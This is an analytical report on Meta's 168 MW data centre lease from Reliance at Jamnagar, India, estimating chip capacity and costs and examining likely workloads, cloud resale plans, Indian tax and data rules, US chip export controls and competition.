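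The Asian influence on Project OT concerned how to organise teams and did not involve moving American jobs to Asia. Executives admired startups in Asia that had arranged their staff around AI, and Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, said practices in the Singapore office had inspired teams in California and New York.

Meta cut engineers, product staff and managers, whose work could not move to the data centre itself. Sites of this size usually employ a few hundred people at most, mainly technicians, electricians and guards, and Reliance has agreed to provide the operational services at Jamnagar. Meta could move the work to offices in India without leasing a data centre there, since engineers can use computers on another continent. A rise in Indian hiring for the same kinds of jobs would be evidence of such a move, but Meta does not report headcount by country in its quarterly results, and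 it does not mention relocation in any of its published memos on the cuts.

The sums involved are no better evidence that the job cuts are linked to the Jamnagar lease. At the assumed $400,000 a job, cutting 8,000 jobs would save about 16 times the estimated $202 million annual rent, but that saving could pay many of Meta's other bills, and the rent probably won't begin until 2028. Reliance was also reportedly discussing the use of Jamnagar with Meta in March 2025, ten months before the retreat at which Zuckerberg's team devised Project OT.

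## What 168 megawatts adds to Meta's computing capacity

Jamnagar's 168 MW equals about 3% of the capacity Meta plans at its four largest American campuses. The site could hold roughly 88,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These would cost Meta about $5 billion, more than the estimated rent for 15 years. Since the building is not due until about mid-2028, Meta can put off most of that purchase until at least 2027.

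### Jamnagar beside Meta's other sites

Meta's first one-gigawatt computing cluster is Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. Meta planned to start using it in 2026 and assembled it from its own buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space nearby. Hyperion, the Louisiana campus that Meta shares with Blue Owl's funds, should reach about 2 GW by 2030 and could later grow to 5 GW. The table also includes Meta's contracts with CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computers.

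| Site or contract | Place | Size | Date | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Ohio | 1 GW | 2026 | Mostly owned, with some rented space |
| Lebanon | Indiana | 1 GW | Late 2027 or early 2028 | Owned |
| El Paso | Texas | 1 GW | First capacity in 2028 | Leased from a venture in which Meta owns 20% |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | About 2 GW, later up to 5 GW | Leases start in 2029 | Leased from a venture in which Meta owns 20% |
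| Jamnagar | India | 168 MW | About mid-2028 | Leased from Reliance |
| Singapore | Singapore | About 150 MW | Announced in 2018 | Owned |
| Luleå, Clonee and Odense | Sweden, Ireland and Denmark | Not published | Opened between 2013 and 2019 | Owned |
| CoreWeave contracts | Not disclosed | $14.2 billion and $21 billion of computing | Into the early 2030s | Rented computers |

The four American campuses total 5 GW, or 8 GW if Hyperion reaches its full size, which would reduce Jamnagar's share to 2%. Meta wants tens of gigawatts this decade, and 168 MW would be less than 1% of even 20 GW.

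Jamnagar looks larger when compared with the computers Meta already runs. Meta used about 15 TWh of electricity in 2023, an average of 1.7 GW. A site drawing 200 MW would have added about 12% to that, though the fleet has grown a great deal since. Jamnagar would also be slightly bigger than the Singapore data centre, the only other one in Asia that Meta has designed for itself. Meta doesn't publish a list of the space it rents abroad, so outsiders can't calculate Jamnagar's share of its foreign capacity.

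### How many accelerators would fit

Nvidia's GB200 rack is a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell accelerators along with ordinary processors and network switches. It draws about 120 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's documentation, which works out to 1.67 kilowatts per accelerator. Storage, further networking and supporting servers might add 15%, bringing the total to 1.92 kilowatts. At that rate, 168 MW would power about 88,000 accelerators.

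This assumes that all 168 MW reaches the computers, as the phrase "critical load" in the notice from Meta's lawyers suggests. If the figure covers the whole site, some of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses. Meta reports that this overhead adds less than a tenth to the computers' power use across its own data centres, but many of those are in cooler or drier places than the Gulf of Kutch. If the overhead adds a fifth at Jamnagar, 140 MW is left for the computers.

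By 2028 Meta would probably install Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, or something newer. A 72-chip Rubin rack might draw about 200 kilowatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per chip after adding the same 15%. The costs below again assume $30 million per megawatt of computers.

| | 168 MW for the computers | 168 MW for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Power available to computers | 168 MW | 140 MW |
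| Blackwell chips | 88,000 | 73,000 |
| Rubin chips | 53,000 | 44,000 |
| Cost of filling the site | $5.0 billion | $4.2 billion |

Fewer Rubin chips would still do more work because each is much faster. At the ratio Reliance gave for its own 120 MW, 168 MW would provide as much computing power as about 280,000 of the older H100s.

Pricing the chips as complete racks gives a similar figure. At about $3.5 million each, the 1,220 racks needed for 88,000 Blackwell chips would cost $4.3 billion, and adding a fifth for networking and storage brings the total to $5.1 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI site needs about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, 168 MW would need $5.9 billion.

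TNW puts the cost of the Louisiana campus at $200 billion, far above the joint venture's $27 billion development cost. The larger figure makes sense if it includes the servers and covers all 5 GW, which works out to $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, Jamnagar's 168 MW would cost $6.7 billion, close to the sum of $5 billion for servers and the $1.2-2.4 billion that Reliance might spend on the buildings.

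These estimates assume that Meta fills every hall with AI servers. Ordinary servers for Instagram and WhatsApp would cost less, and Meta also designs some of its own chips. But servers last only five or six years, so Meta would fill the site nearly three times during a 15-year lease. It could then spend well over $10 billion on equipment, compared with an estimated $3.0 billion in rent.

### What Meta might run there

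The companies have said only that Jamnagar will serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business and AI. According to Meta's transcript of its July results call, Zuckerberg said a substantial amount of the company's computing goes to training. The rest supports its apps, new consumer products and services for businesses. All of these could run at Jamnagar, but their requirements differ.

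The location would help most with choosing posts and adverts for Indian users. Meta's systems have to make these choices in a fraction of a second each time someone opens an app, so saving about 140 milliseconds on the round trip to the United States is useful. This work has also become more demanding. Li told investors that a large language model now processes every public Reels and feed post on Instagram, and that Meta had begun using such models to predict the best advert for each person. Early pilots that used language models to understand users' preferences raised in-app conversions (sales or other actions that follow an advert) on Instagram by 1%. Separate improvements to Meta's advertising models raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7%.

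Meta can analyse a post anywhere before a user sees it. The final choice of which posts to show depends on what the user has just watched or clicked, so a data centre in India would need a constantly updated copy of that activity. Good links to Meta's other sites would therefore matter more than a very large number of accelerators. If Reliance delivered the site late, Meta could keep serving India from its existing data centres, though responses would be somewhat slower.

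The Jamnagar data centre would also suit answering Indian users' questions to Meta AI. India is WhatsApp's largest market, and Zuckerberg said that people use Meta AI more on WhatsApp than anywhere else. One copy of a large model can run on a single rack or a few racks, so Meta could open the site one hall at a time and add copies as demand grew. Being closer to users would matter less for Meta AI than for posts and adverts.

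Muse, Meta's new AI agent, could need far more computing than a chatbot because it carries out long tasks in the background. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), Meta had not yet launched it worldwide because of the heavy computing cost, but was building enough capacity for more than 1 billion users over the next few years. About 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it each day. If 100 million Indians set it up and used it equally often, 88,000 chips would have to serve 25 million people a day, or about 284 per chip. That might be plenty of chips for brief questions but too few for agents that work for hours, unless Meta meets Zuckerberg's goal of making Muse ten times more efficient within a year.

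Muse also gives Meta a reason to use an Indian data centre for Americans, so the computers there may not mainly serve Indians. 东方财富网 reported that Muse users' purchases averaged more than $200 and that Meta's American users already bring in hundreds of dollars each a year. Indian users bring in much less. While computing is scarce, Meta could earn more by running American users' agents at Jamnagar, and the extra 150 milliseconds of delay would hardly affect a task that takes minutes.

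Training requires many accelerators in one place, connected closely enough to exchange results after every step. Jamnagar would be enormous by the standards of 2024, since Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s, but Prometheus has about six times the power. Gerut described Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, as Meta's first frontier model. Meta was already developing larger models, which it would probably train at its gigawatt sites.

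Meta could try to train a single model on Jamnagar's chips and an American cluster together, but the network would make this difficult. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) produces about 2 terabytes of corrections at each step. Sending them over a dedicated link of 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds, possibly longer than the step itself. Researchers have developed methods that exchange corrections less often, but these can make training less efficient.

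Other training work would suit Jamnagar better. Meta trains smaller, cheaper models to imitate its best ones, and this may need only part of a site. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Jamnagar could generate the attempts and send them to a larger cluster, because they don't all have to finish at the same time. For this kind of work, the site's power supply matters much more than its distance from users.

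Jamnagar will therefore most likely run a mixture of advertising, post selection and AI inference, with training when there is spare capacity. This fits both companies' descriptions, though Meta could change the mixture before or after 2028. The number of Nvidia racks Meta installs would be a useful clue to the mixture, because choosing adverts and posts alone would hardly require 88,000 of the most expensive chips.

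### A building first and servers later

Jamnagar will open too late to relieve Meta's present shortage of computing. Li said in July that the company's plans were aimed at "maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity", and that capacity available soon was generally worth more than capacity available later. She said Meta's spare computing had proved very valuable in the past for expanding products such as Reels.

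Li said that for 2028 and beyond, Meta would prepare data centres and networks first and decide about servers when it could better judge its needs. This fits Jamnagar much better than its approach for earlier years. Buildings last through several generations of chips, so Meta can prepare one before it knows which servers it wants or how many.

At Jamnagar, Meta could postpone the much larger expense of servers. It might have to order them six to twelve months before they arrive, so it would not need to commit until the second half of 2027. If it then had too little work for the site, it could leave the halls empty and pay only the rent of about $202 million a year. If it had already filled them with $5 billion of servers lasting five and a half years, an idle year would cost about $1.1 billion, made up of the rent and roughly $900 million of the servers' value. Waiting also lets Meta buy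 newer chips, which matters because the building's power supply limits how many it can hold.

The option to scale might let Meta postpone more spending. If it allows another 168 MW on the same terms, Meta could watch how people in India use Muse before deciding whether to take on another $202 million of annual rent and another $5 billion of servers. If Meta built its own site instead, as at Lebanon, it would have to spend heavily for almost two years before the site opened.

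The option's value to Meta depends on its deadline and price, which the companies have not disclosed. If Reliance needs two years to build the next phase, Meta would have to decide in mid-2028 to get more capacity in mid-2030. It would know more then than it does now, but it would still have to guess its needs two years ahead. An option at the 2028 market rent would be worth less than one at a fixed rent, though it might still give Meta first claim on scarce power.

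Other commitments are less flexible. Meta appears to have already made some of its decisions for 2028, since it has $287 billion of non-lease contracts falling due after 2027. It also has to settle parts of Jamnagar's design early, because halls that can't power and cool Nvidia's planned racks would limit which servers it could buy. Those racks would draw about 600 kilowatts each, five times as much as a GB200 rack.

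The lease is therefore a sensible way to postpone buying servers, but this was probably not Meta's main reason for choosing Jamnagar. Lebanon and El Paso provide similar flexibility at about six times the size and should open around the same time. Meta can also leave El Paso after four years, while the length of the Jamnagar lease is unknown. Jamnagar adds a location close to Indian users and power that does not depend on the American grid.

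A delay at one site would also do less harm if several were due at about the same time. If the Reliance site were six months late, Meta could send some of the servers to Lebanon or El Paso, provided those sites had space and suitable cooling. The worst case would be a delay at all three sites after Meta had bought the servers.

### Meta's plan to sell computing

Meta could sell any computing capacity it doesn't need at Jamnagar, and in 2026 it began to consider selling spare capacity across its data centres. This was a change from October 2025, when Meta said in its results that its computing needs were growing faster than it had expected and that it would meet them by building data centres and buying from cloud providers (Meta, 2025).

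On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to sell spare computing capacity. The plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta's shares rose by more than 10%. CoreWeave's fell by 10.8% and those of Nebius, a similar company based in the Netherlands, fell by 12.4%, because investors feared that Meta, an important customer of both companies, would buy less from them and compete with them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, noted that the business would also compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

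The plan had two forms, according to クラウド Watch's *Metaがクラウド外販事業に進出？* (2026), a Japanese technology column. One resembled Amazon's Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models without managing the computers that run them, and the other resembled CoreWeave, which rents out the computers. The difference matters for Jamnagar. Meta could sell access to its models from any data centre and move the work between sites, but a customer renting computers might want particular racks at Jamnagar for years, and Meta could not easily take them back for its own use.

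Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring selling computing capacity, according to Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026). News of preliminary talks with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed about a week later. Anthropic might pay more than $10 billion in monthly instalments over two years, according to a New York Times report relayed by The News International in *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) described the possible deal as a step into a new line of business for Meta.

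A deal of $10 billion over two years comes to about $417 million a month. Anthropic was already paying SpaceX three times as much for computing, $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026). If Meta charged $3 an hour for each accelerator, Anthropic's $5 billion a year would rent about 190,000, more than twice the number of Blackwell chips that would fit at Jamnagar.

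At the same assumed price, selling computing is tempting. If 88,000 chips at Jamnagar were busy all the time, they would bring in about $2.3 billion a year. The servers would lose about $900 million of their value each year, and rent and electricity would cost another $320 million. Leaving aside interest, staff and taxes, Meta could cut its price to about $1.60 per chip per hour before it lost money. But it would earn much less if many of the chips stood idle, and newer chips could push prices down before 2028.

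Zuckerberg nevertheless wants to keep most of Meta's computing capacity. When an analyst asked in July why the company was buying capacity while considering offers for its own, he replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He said it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit when the company could earn a higher margin from AI services. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* that Zuckerberg had presented the cloud business as "more of a side quest than a core business".

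Li argued, more practically, that selling some computing could help pay for construction while leaving Meta able to use the capacity itself later. That would work best with short contracts, such as the two-year one discussed with Anthropic. Ten-year contracts would give Meta steadier income but remove much of its flexibility.

By October Meta was putting more emphasis on selling its models. In 东方财富网's abridged translation of the results call, Zuckerberg introduced an enterprise platform, led by CJ Desai, that would offer businesses Meta's models, a programming tool called Muse Code and other services. He argued that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so Meta should sell as much profitable inference as it can. In that translation, his opening remarks did not list computer rental among the platform's services.

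Meta appears not to have signed an agreement with Anthropic by early December, so selling computing was still a plan, although its business selling access to its models was growing. Buyers' interest in July is good evidence that Meta could have found customers then, but weaker evidence that it could fill any space it doesn't need at Jamnagar in 2028, because other companies are also building quickly. Li expected capacity to remain tight "for the foreseeable future", but she was explaining a large investment to shareholders and had reason to be optimistic.

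The Jamnagar lease might also restrict how Meta uses the site. Landlords often limit whom a tenant can bring into a building, and Reliance itself sells AI computing to Indian customers. Reliance might accept a foreign AI company renting Meta's servers but object if Meta competed for the same Indian customers. Neither company has disclosed what the lease allows.

### Control and dependence

Meta has never built its own data centre in India, and leasing from Reliance means it does not have to find land, power and a builder there or pay for construction. TNW listed cheaper land and available power among India's attractions, and reported that AI demand was straining American and European grids.

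In return, Meta will depend on one group for almost everything except the computers. At its own site, Meta could replace a poor maintenance contractor without changing its other suppliers, but a maintenance dispute at Jamnagar would be with the company that also controls the power and the network. A good contract would compensate Meta for failures, but it would not restore service during an outage.

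Reliance's staff will also work near equipment that holds Meta's models and users' data. Meta can encrypt the data and control who enters the server rooms, as tenants of shared data centres commonly do, but it has to trust Reliance more than it would its own employees. Indian data rules and American controls on advanced chips could further limit what Meta runs there.

Jamnagar faces a military risk that Meta's American campuses don't. The site is about 200 km from the Pakistani border, beside a refinery that is one of India's most valuable industrial targets. India closed Jamnagar's airport to civilian flights during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. Damage to the refinery's power or water systems could stop the data centre even if nothing hit the building.

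Meta can limit these risks by keeping copies of its data elsewhere and moving work when a site fails. For years it has designed its apps to survive the loss of a whole data centre. Losing 168 MW would not seriously weaken a fleet of several gigawatts, though Indian users might notice that apps were slower. The risk would grow if Meta used its option to expand the site. At 1 GW, Jamnagar would be as large as Prometheus, and Meta's other sites might not have enough spare capacity to take over its work.

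Reliance would also depend on Meta, because it is designing the halls for one customer. If Meta were unhappy, it could decline to expand or warn other tenants away from the campus. Meta therefore has the most influence before it takes up the option. Once it has installed billions of dollars of servers, moving them would mean months of lost use, which would strengthen Reliance's position in renewal negotiations.

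## Indian tax and data rules and US chip rules that affect the lease

Reliance said in announcing the lease that the project fits government priorities that treat data centres as "strategic national infrastructure". The main policy behind that claim is an Indian income tax exemption until March 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres. Meta may not qualify, because it apparently plans to own the servers. Indian law does not generally require Meta to keep its users' data in the country, and the US rules in force in late 2026 allow it to send advanced chips there.

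Official policy gives some support for describing data centres as infrastructure. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* compares their status with that of roads and power, and the Press Information Bureau, which publishes Indian government statements, calls them "critical digital infrastructure". The label alone gives a foreign tenant no rights. In 2022 India added data centres of 5 MW or more to its official list of infrastructure, which makes long-term loans easier to get. That helps Reliance as the builder, but it helps Meta only if cheaper borrowing lowers the rent.

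### Why servers can lead to an Indian tax bill

Indian law allows the government to tax a foreign company that has no office in the country. According to Taxscan, an Indian tax news site, a company can become taxable if its Indian transactions exceed 20 million rupees (about $210,000) or it deals with more than 300,000 users there. Meta easily passes both thresholds. But India's tax treaties with the United States and with Ireland, where Meta has its international headquarters, generally allow India to tax business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" in India, usually a fixed place of business such as an office or factory.

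Computers can count as a foreign company's taxable presence in India. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes two cases. In 2007 a Delhi tribunal ruled against Galileo, a foreign flight-booking company that had supplied Indian travel agents with terminals it effectively controlled. In 2018 a tax authority reached a similar conclusion about MasterCard's processing machines, even though an Indian subsidiary owned and maintained them. Both decisions were based on the foreign company's control of the machines and its use of them for its core business.

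A data centre full of Meta's servers would be a much larger presence than a travel agent's terminal. India could tax only the profit from work done there, but companies and tax officers can argue for years over the amount. In the Galileo case, the tribunal assigned 15% of the Indian booking revenue to India, and no tax was due because the company had already paid its Indian distributor more than that. But India taxes large foreign companies at about 38%, so if it attributed $500 million of Meta's yearly profit to Jamnagar, the tax would be about $190 million, nearly as much as the estimated rent.

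### The tax holiday to 2047

The budget of 1 February 2026 offered foreign companies a way to avoid this risk. The Ministry of Finance's *Exemption from Minimum Alternate Tax (MAT) to All Non-Residents* (2026) describes a tax holiday for any foreign company that sells cloud services worldwide using data centres in India. Parliament enacted the tax holiday in March and loosened its terms in August. Many summaries from the spring are therefore out of date.

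The March law required the government to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name, and required an Indian company to own and operate the data centre. *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), published by the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, removed both approval requirements and allowed the Indian operator to lease the site instead of owning it. The bill became law on 17 August and applies from 1 April 2026, according to Corpseed's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026).

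The exemption covers income that a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services". After the August changes, it has these conditions:

- An Indian company operates the data centre, whether it owns or leases it.
- The foreign company does not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources.
- The foreign company makes all its sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.
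- The foreign company keeps and files the information that the tax authorities require.

The government can also set further conditions for the data centre. Corpseed listed these among the details still to come and advised companies to check them before claiming the exemption.

Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026) illustrates the reseller condition with an invented Singapore company, SCloud. SCloud rents servers from an Indian data centre for 700,000 rupees a month and sells a cloud service to an Indian reseller for 1.35 million rupees. The reseller charges an Indian customer 1.8 million rupees. India taxes the profits of the data centre and the reseller, but not SCloud's income from the reseller.

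Other accounts treat sales to Indian users differently. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* says the exemption covers only income from overseas customers, and the finance ministry said that income from domestic activity would remain taxable, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026). The law's wording fits Taxmann's reading better, because there would be little need for a rule on how to sell to Indian users if those sales could never qualify. The ministry may have meant that the reseller's profit stays taxable, but the tax authorities could still read the exemption more narrowly.

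The holiday covers 21 tax years. If Jamnagar opens in mid-2028, nearly 19 of them will remain, enough to cover a 15-year lease. The holiday is only for foreign companies, so it doesn't exempt Reliance's profit from the rent.

### Whether Meta would qualify

Meta does not need to be a cloud company to qualify, because the law refers only to "a foreign company", although ministers described the policy as help for cloud providers. The ownership condition is a much bigger obstacle, because Meta will apparently bring its own servers. If its American or Irish company owns them, that company will own much of the data centre's computing equipment.

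Taxmann argued that the exemption would not cover a tenant that brings its own servers. The law defines data centre services as those a data centre provides using infrastructure that includes servers and storage, according to the budget memorandum reproduced in TaxHeal's *Exemption to a foreign company on any income arising in India* (2026). On this reading, a company that rents only halls, power and cooling does not buy the full service. Meta could reply that its servers are its own property and not a resource "of" the data centre. That argument is not absurd, but few companies would want to rely on it when installing $5 billion of equipment. Taxmann was analysing the original bill, but the August changes left the condition on ownership unchanged.

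Meta might solve the problem with a subsidiary in India that leases the halls from Reliance, buys the servers and sells computing to Meta's foreign companies. The August law expressly allows an Indian company to operate a leased data centre. Under the March version, this arrangement would have failed because Reliance, not the operator, owned the building.

The budget's rule for related companies would then matter. A multinational can reduce its tax by charging artificial prices between its subsidiaries, so tax officers check those prices. Under the rule, known as a safe harbour, they will generally accept the price if the Indian company charges the related foreign company cost plus 15%. Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce disputes.

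Based on the estimates for rent, electricity and server depreciation, a Meta subsidiary at Jamnagar would have yearly costs of about $1.2 billion. A 15% margin on those costs would give it a taxable profit of roughly $180 million, and Indian company tax of about 25% would take $46 million. Knowing that amount in advance could be worth more to Meta than the rate itself. The safe harbour covers only dealings between related companies, so it would not apply to the rent paid to Reliance. Indian rules generally treat companies as related when one holds at least 26% of the other's votes, and Meta has no known stake of that size in Reliance Industries.

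The subsidiary would not remove all the risk. In the MasterCard case, an Indian subsidiary owned the machines, but they still counted as the foreign company's presence. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that a foreign company with significant control over servers in India could have a permanent establishment and lose the exemption. In Taxmann's example, SCloud manages virtual machines over the internet but has no physical control. Meta's engineers would probably want much more control, because they design the hardware and move work around the whole fleet.

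If "users" means the businesses that buy adverts, Meta would also have to sell all its Indian adverts through an Indian company. Its Indian subsidiary has resold advertising for some years, so Meta may already meet much of this condition. But the condition covers all sales, so even a small subscription bought directly from a foreign Meta company might break it.

It is also uncertain which income the exemption would cover. Vasudevan and colleagues considered the coverage "less clear" for platforms that use data centres only behind the scenes. They argued that a video service's whole subscription income should not be exempt just because the service stores films in India. The same reasoning would apply to Meta's advertising income. The exemption would be most useful for foreign income, for example if Jamnagar ran AI agents for Americans and India tried to tax part of the profit.

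Whether Meta qualifies is therefore unsettled. It probably does not if a foreign Meta company owns the servers, but it has a reasonable case if an Indian subsidiary owns and really operates them. Meta and Reliance have not disclosed which Meta company signed the lease or will buy the equipment.

### Gujarat's incentives

The state government offers separate help. India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026) describes incentives lasting 20 years, including capital subsidies and power tariff support, as well as a simpler approval process and requirements to use green power. The article appeared in August, almost two months after the companies announced the lease in June, and the project may not meet the policy's rules on dates. Reliance's announcement did not mention any state subsidy.

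A capital subsidy would normally go to Reliance, which is paying for the buildings. Help with electricity costs could go to Meta, because it has agreed to cover the full energy cost. For example, a subsidy of one rupee per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $15 million a year, or 13% of the estimated power bill, if the site used 1.47 TWh. The benefit might be smaller if the site's power came from Reliance's own solar panels in Kutch and the subsidy applied only to electricity from the public grid.

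### Data protection and the duty to store data in India

India's main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of the duties. That deadline falls about a year before Jamnagar is due to open. Companies will generally need consent or another reason recognised by the law to use personal data. They must also protect it and report breaches. The largest penalty is 2.5 billion rupees, about $26 million.

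The Act also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in India, so Meta will have the same basic duties whether it stores an Indian user's photographs in Jamnagar or Ohio. The Act allows companies to transfer data abroad unless the government restricts such transfers, and does not generally require them to store data in India.

The rules do allow the government to be stricter with companies it designates as "significant" because they handle a lot of data or especially sensitive data. It can order these companies to keep specified kinds of personal data in India, though the rules don't list which kinds. Meta is an obvious candidate because it has hundreds of millions of Indian users. If the government used this power widely, Meta would need computers in India, and a site it had already leased would become much more valuable.

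Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required payment companies to store their full payment records only in India, and this rule applies to payments on WhatsApp. These records need very little space compared with videos or AI models. They would fit on a few racks in any Indian data centre, so the rule can't explain a 168 MW lease.

Meta's other reasons to be in India, such as faster apps and more computing capacity, are commercial rather than legal. India Briefing's *Data Centre Colocation in India* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, promotes the country's data centres for their connectivity, security, flexible capacity and tax benefits.

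The Act also exempts Indian companies from most of its duties when they process data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign company, although they must still keep the data secure. A Meta subsidiary running computers at Jamnagar for the group's American services could probably use this exemption. American and European privacy laws would still apply to Meta's companies outside India, and Meta would need extra legal safeguards before sending European users' data to India.

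### US rules on sending chips to India

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators mainly to keep them from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which destinations and buyers need a licence. Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of chips being diverted. India is not one of those five countries, and it is outside the three restricted groups because the United States has grouped it with close export partners since 2018. Meta should therefore generally need no licence to send Blackwell or Rubin servers to Jamnagar,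 as long as it isn't passing them to a forbidden user.

Even in the five added countries, the rule excludes shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, and to their subsidiaries, if the exporter reports the shipments. An Indian subsidiary of Meta would count as an Indian operator under the tax law, and its American parent would bring it within this exclusion if the United States ever treated India like Malaysia.

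The new rule could restrict Meta's customers more than its own work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop restricted users from evading export controls by using chips in another country. A data centre now needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. If Meta sells spare computing at Jamnagar, it will have to check who ultimately owns each customer.

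Reliance faces more uncertainty over the chips it buys for its own site, because it could not use an exclusion for American companies. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use software that confirms where its chips are. Meta is not a foreign provider, so this should not affect the servers it installs at Jamnagar.

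### What a change before 2028 could do

US chip policy has changed once since Meta and Reliance were reported to be in talks. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and has now formally repealed it, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

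The old rule gives an idea of how strict a future one could be. It put India in a middle group of countries, each with a general allowance of about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. Jamnagar could hold the equivalent of 280,000. Large American companies could apply for a blanket approval instead, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one of these countries. Measured by power, the 168 MW first phase would be within that limit if Meta's AI fleet exceeded 2.4 GW, as its planned sites in Ohio, Indiana and Texas alone would. A 1 GW site in India would need a fleet of more than 14 GW. A rule like this would therefore threaten Meta's option to expand much more than it would threaten the first phase.

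If the United States added India to the current list of five countries, Meta could probably continue with extra paperwork. A worldwide licensing system without an exclusion for American companies would be more serious. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed a stricter global system as a possible replacement for that rule, but the administration has instead chosen controls on particular countries and users. Such a system looks unlikely for India at present, but the November rule came quickly, so Meta might get little warning.

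Meta will probably order the servers in the second half of 2027. If a new US export rule came before then, Meta could order fewer or send them elsewhere, but it might still owe Reliance about $17 million a month in rent from 2028, unless the lease excuses payment when a government blocks the equipment. Meta could put ordinary servers in some of the halls, but that would be a poor use of a site designed for AI. If the chips were already in India, a new rule would not necessarily force Meta to remove them, but it could make it harder to send replacements and spare parts.

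### The case for the tax holiday and the objections to it

Supporters argue that India gives up little by not taxing foreign income, because companies worried about a tax dispute would put their servers in another country. India would then lose the construction work, the landlord's taxes and the computing capacity. Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, welcomed the August changes for making the exemption depend on conditions in the law instead of individual approvals, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Nasscom's members would benefit, but a company signing a 15-year lease has good reason to want stable rules.

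Critics object that the tax holiday helps some of the world's richest companies and creates few permanent jobs. Khan (2026) argues in *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* that the industry's expansion must remain accountable to society and the environment. Construction can employ thousands of people, but only for a year or two. If the Jamnagar data centre then employed 300 people permanently, every $10 million in tax that India gave up annually would equal about $33,000 per job each year, several times what most Indian technicians earn.

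The August bill does not estimate the lost revenue. Its financial memorandum predicts no additional expenditure, but this does not answer the critics, because forgone tax is not expenditure. The cost depends on how many companies would have come to India without the tax holiday. India gives up tax it would have collected from those companies, but it loses almost nothing by exempting companies that move their servers there because of the holiday, since it would never have taxed that income otherwise.

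Jamnagar is weak evidence for the tax holiday's success. Meta and Reliance announced the lease four months after the budget, which is consistent with the policy helping. But Reliance was reportedly discussing Jamnagar with Meta in March 2025, almost a year before the budget. In June 2026, the law still required the government to approve both the foreign company and the data centre. Meta also had commercial reasons to come to India that did not depend on tax.

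## How the lease affects competition among large technology companies in India

Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced bigger plans for India before Meta leased capacity there. Jamnagar's 168 MW equals about 9% of the data centre capacity operating in India in mid-2026, but the country should have far more by the time the site opens in 2028. The lease makes Meta a serious buyer of data centre space and power in India. It will probably have little effect on who sells cloud services to Indian companies or which AI assistants Indians use. Reliance may gain more than Meta does, because having a famous tenant helps it attract other tenants.

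### Where Meta competes

Large technology companies compete in India to buy buildings and electricity, to sell cloud services to businesses, and to supply AI products to the public. Meta is new to the first market, nearly absent from the second and very strong in the third.

Buyers can find land more easily than power. According to *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which summarises research by the brokerage ICICI Securities, a 50 MW grid connection takes three to five years in some Indian markets. Developers already hold land for more than 10.5 GW of future capacity. The rating agency Crisil expects about three-quarters of new capacity to go to Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad. By March 2030, data centres could need power equal to about 80% of current peak demand in Visakhapatnam, 60% in Mumbai and 20% in Hyderabad, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set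 for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Meta avoids competing for power in those cities by leasing in Jamnagar. It also takes little land or power from its rivals, because Reliance owns the site and plans to generate much of the electricity itself.

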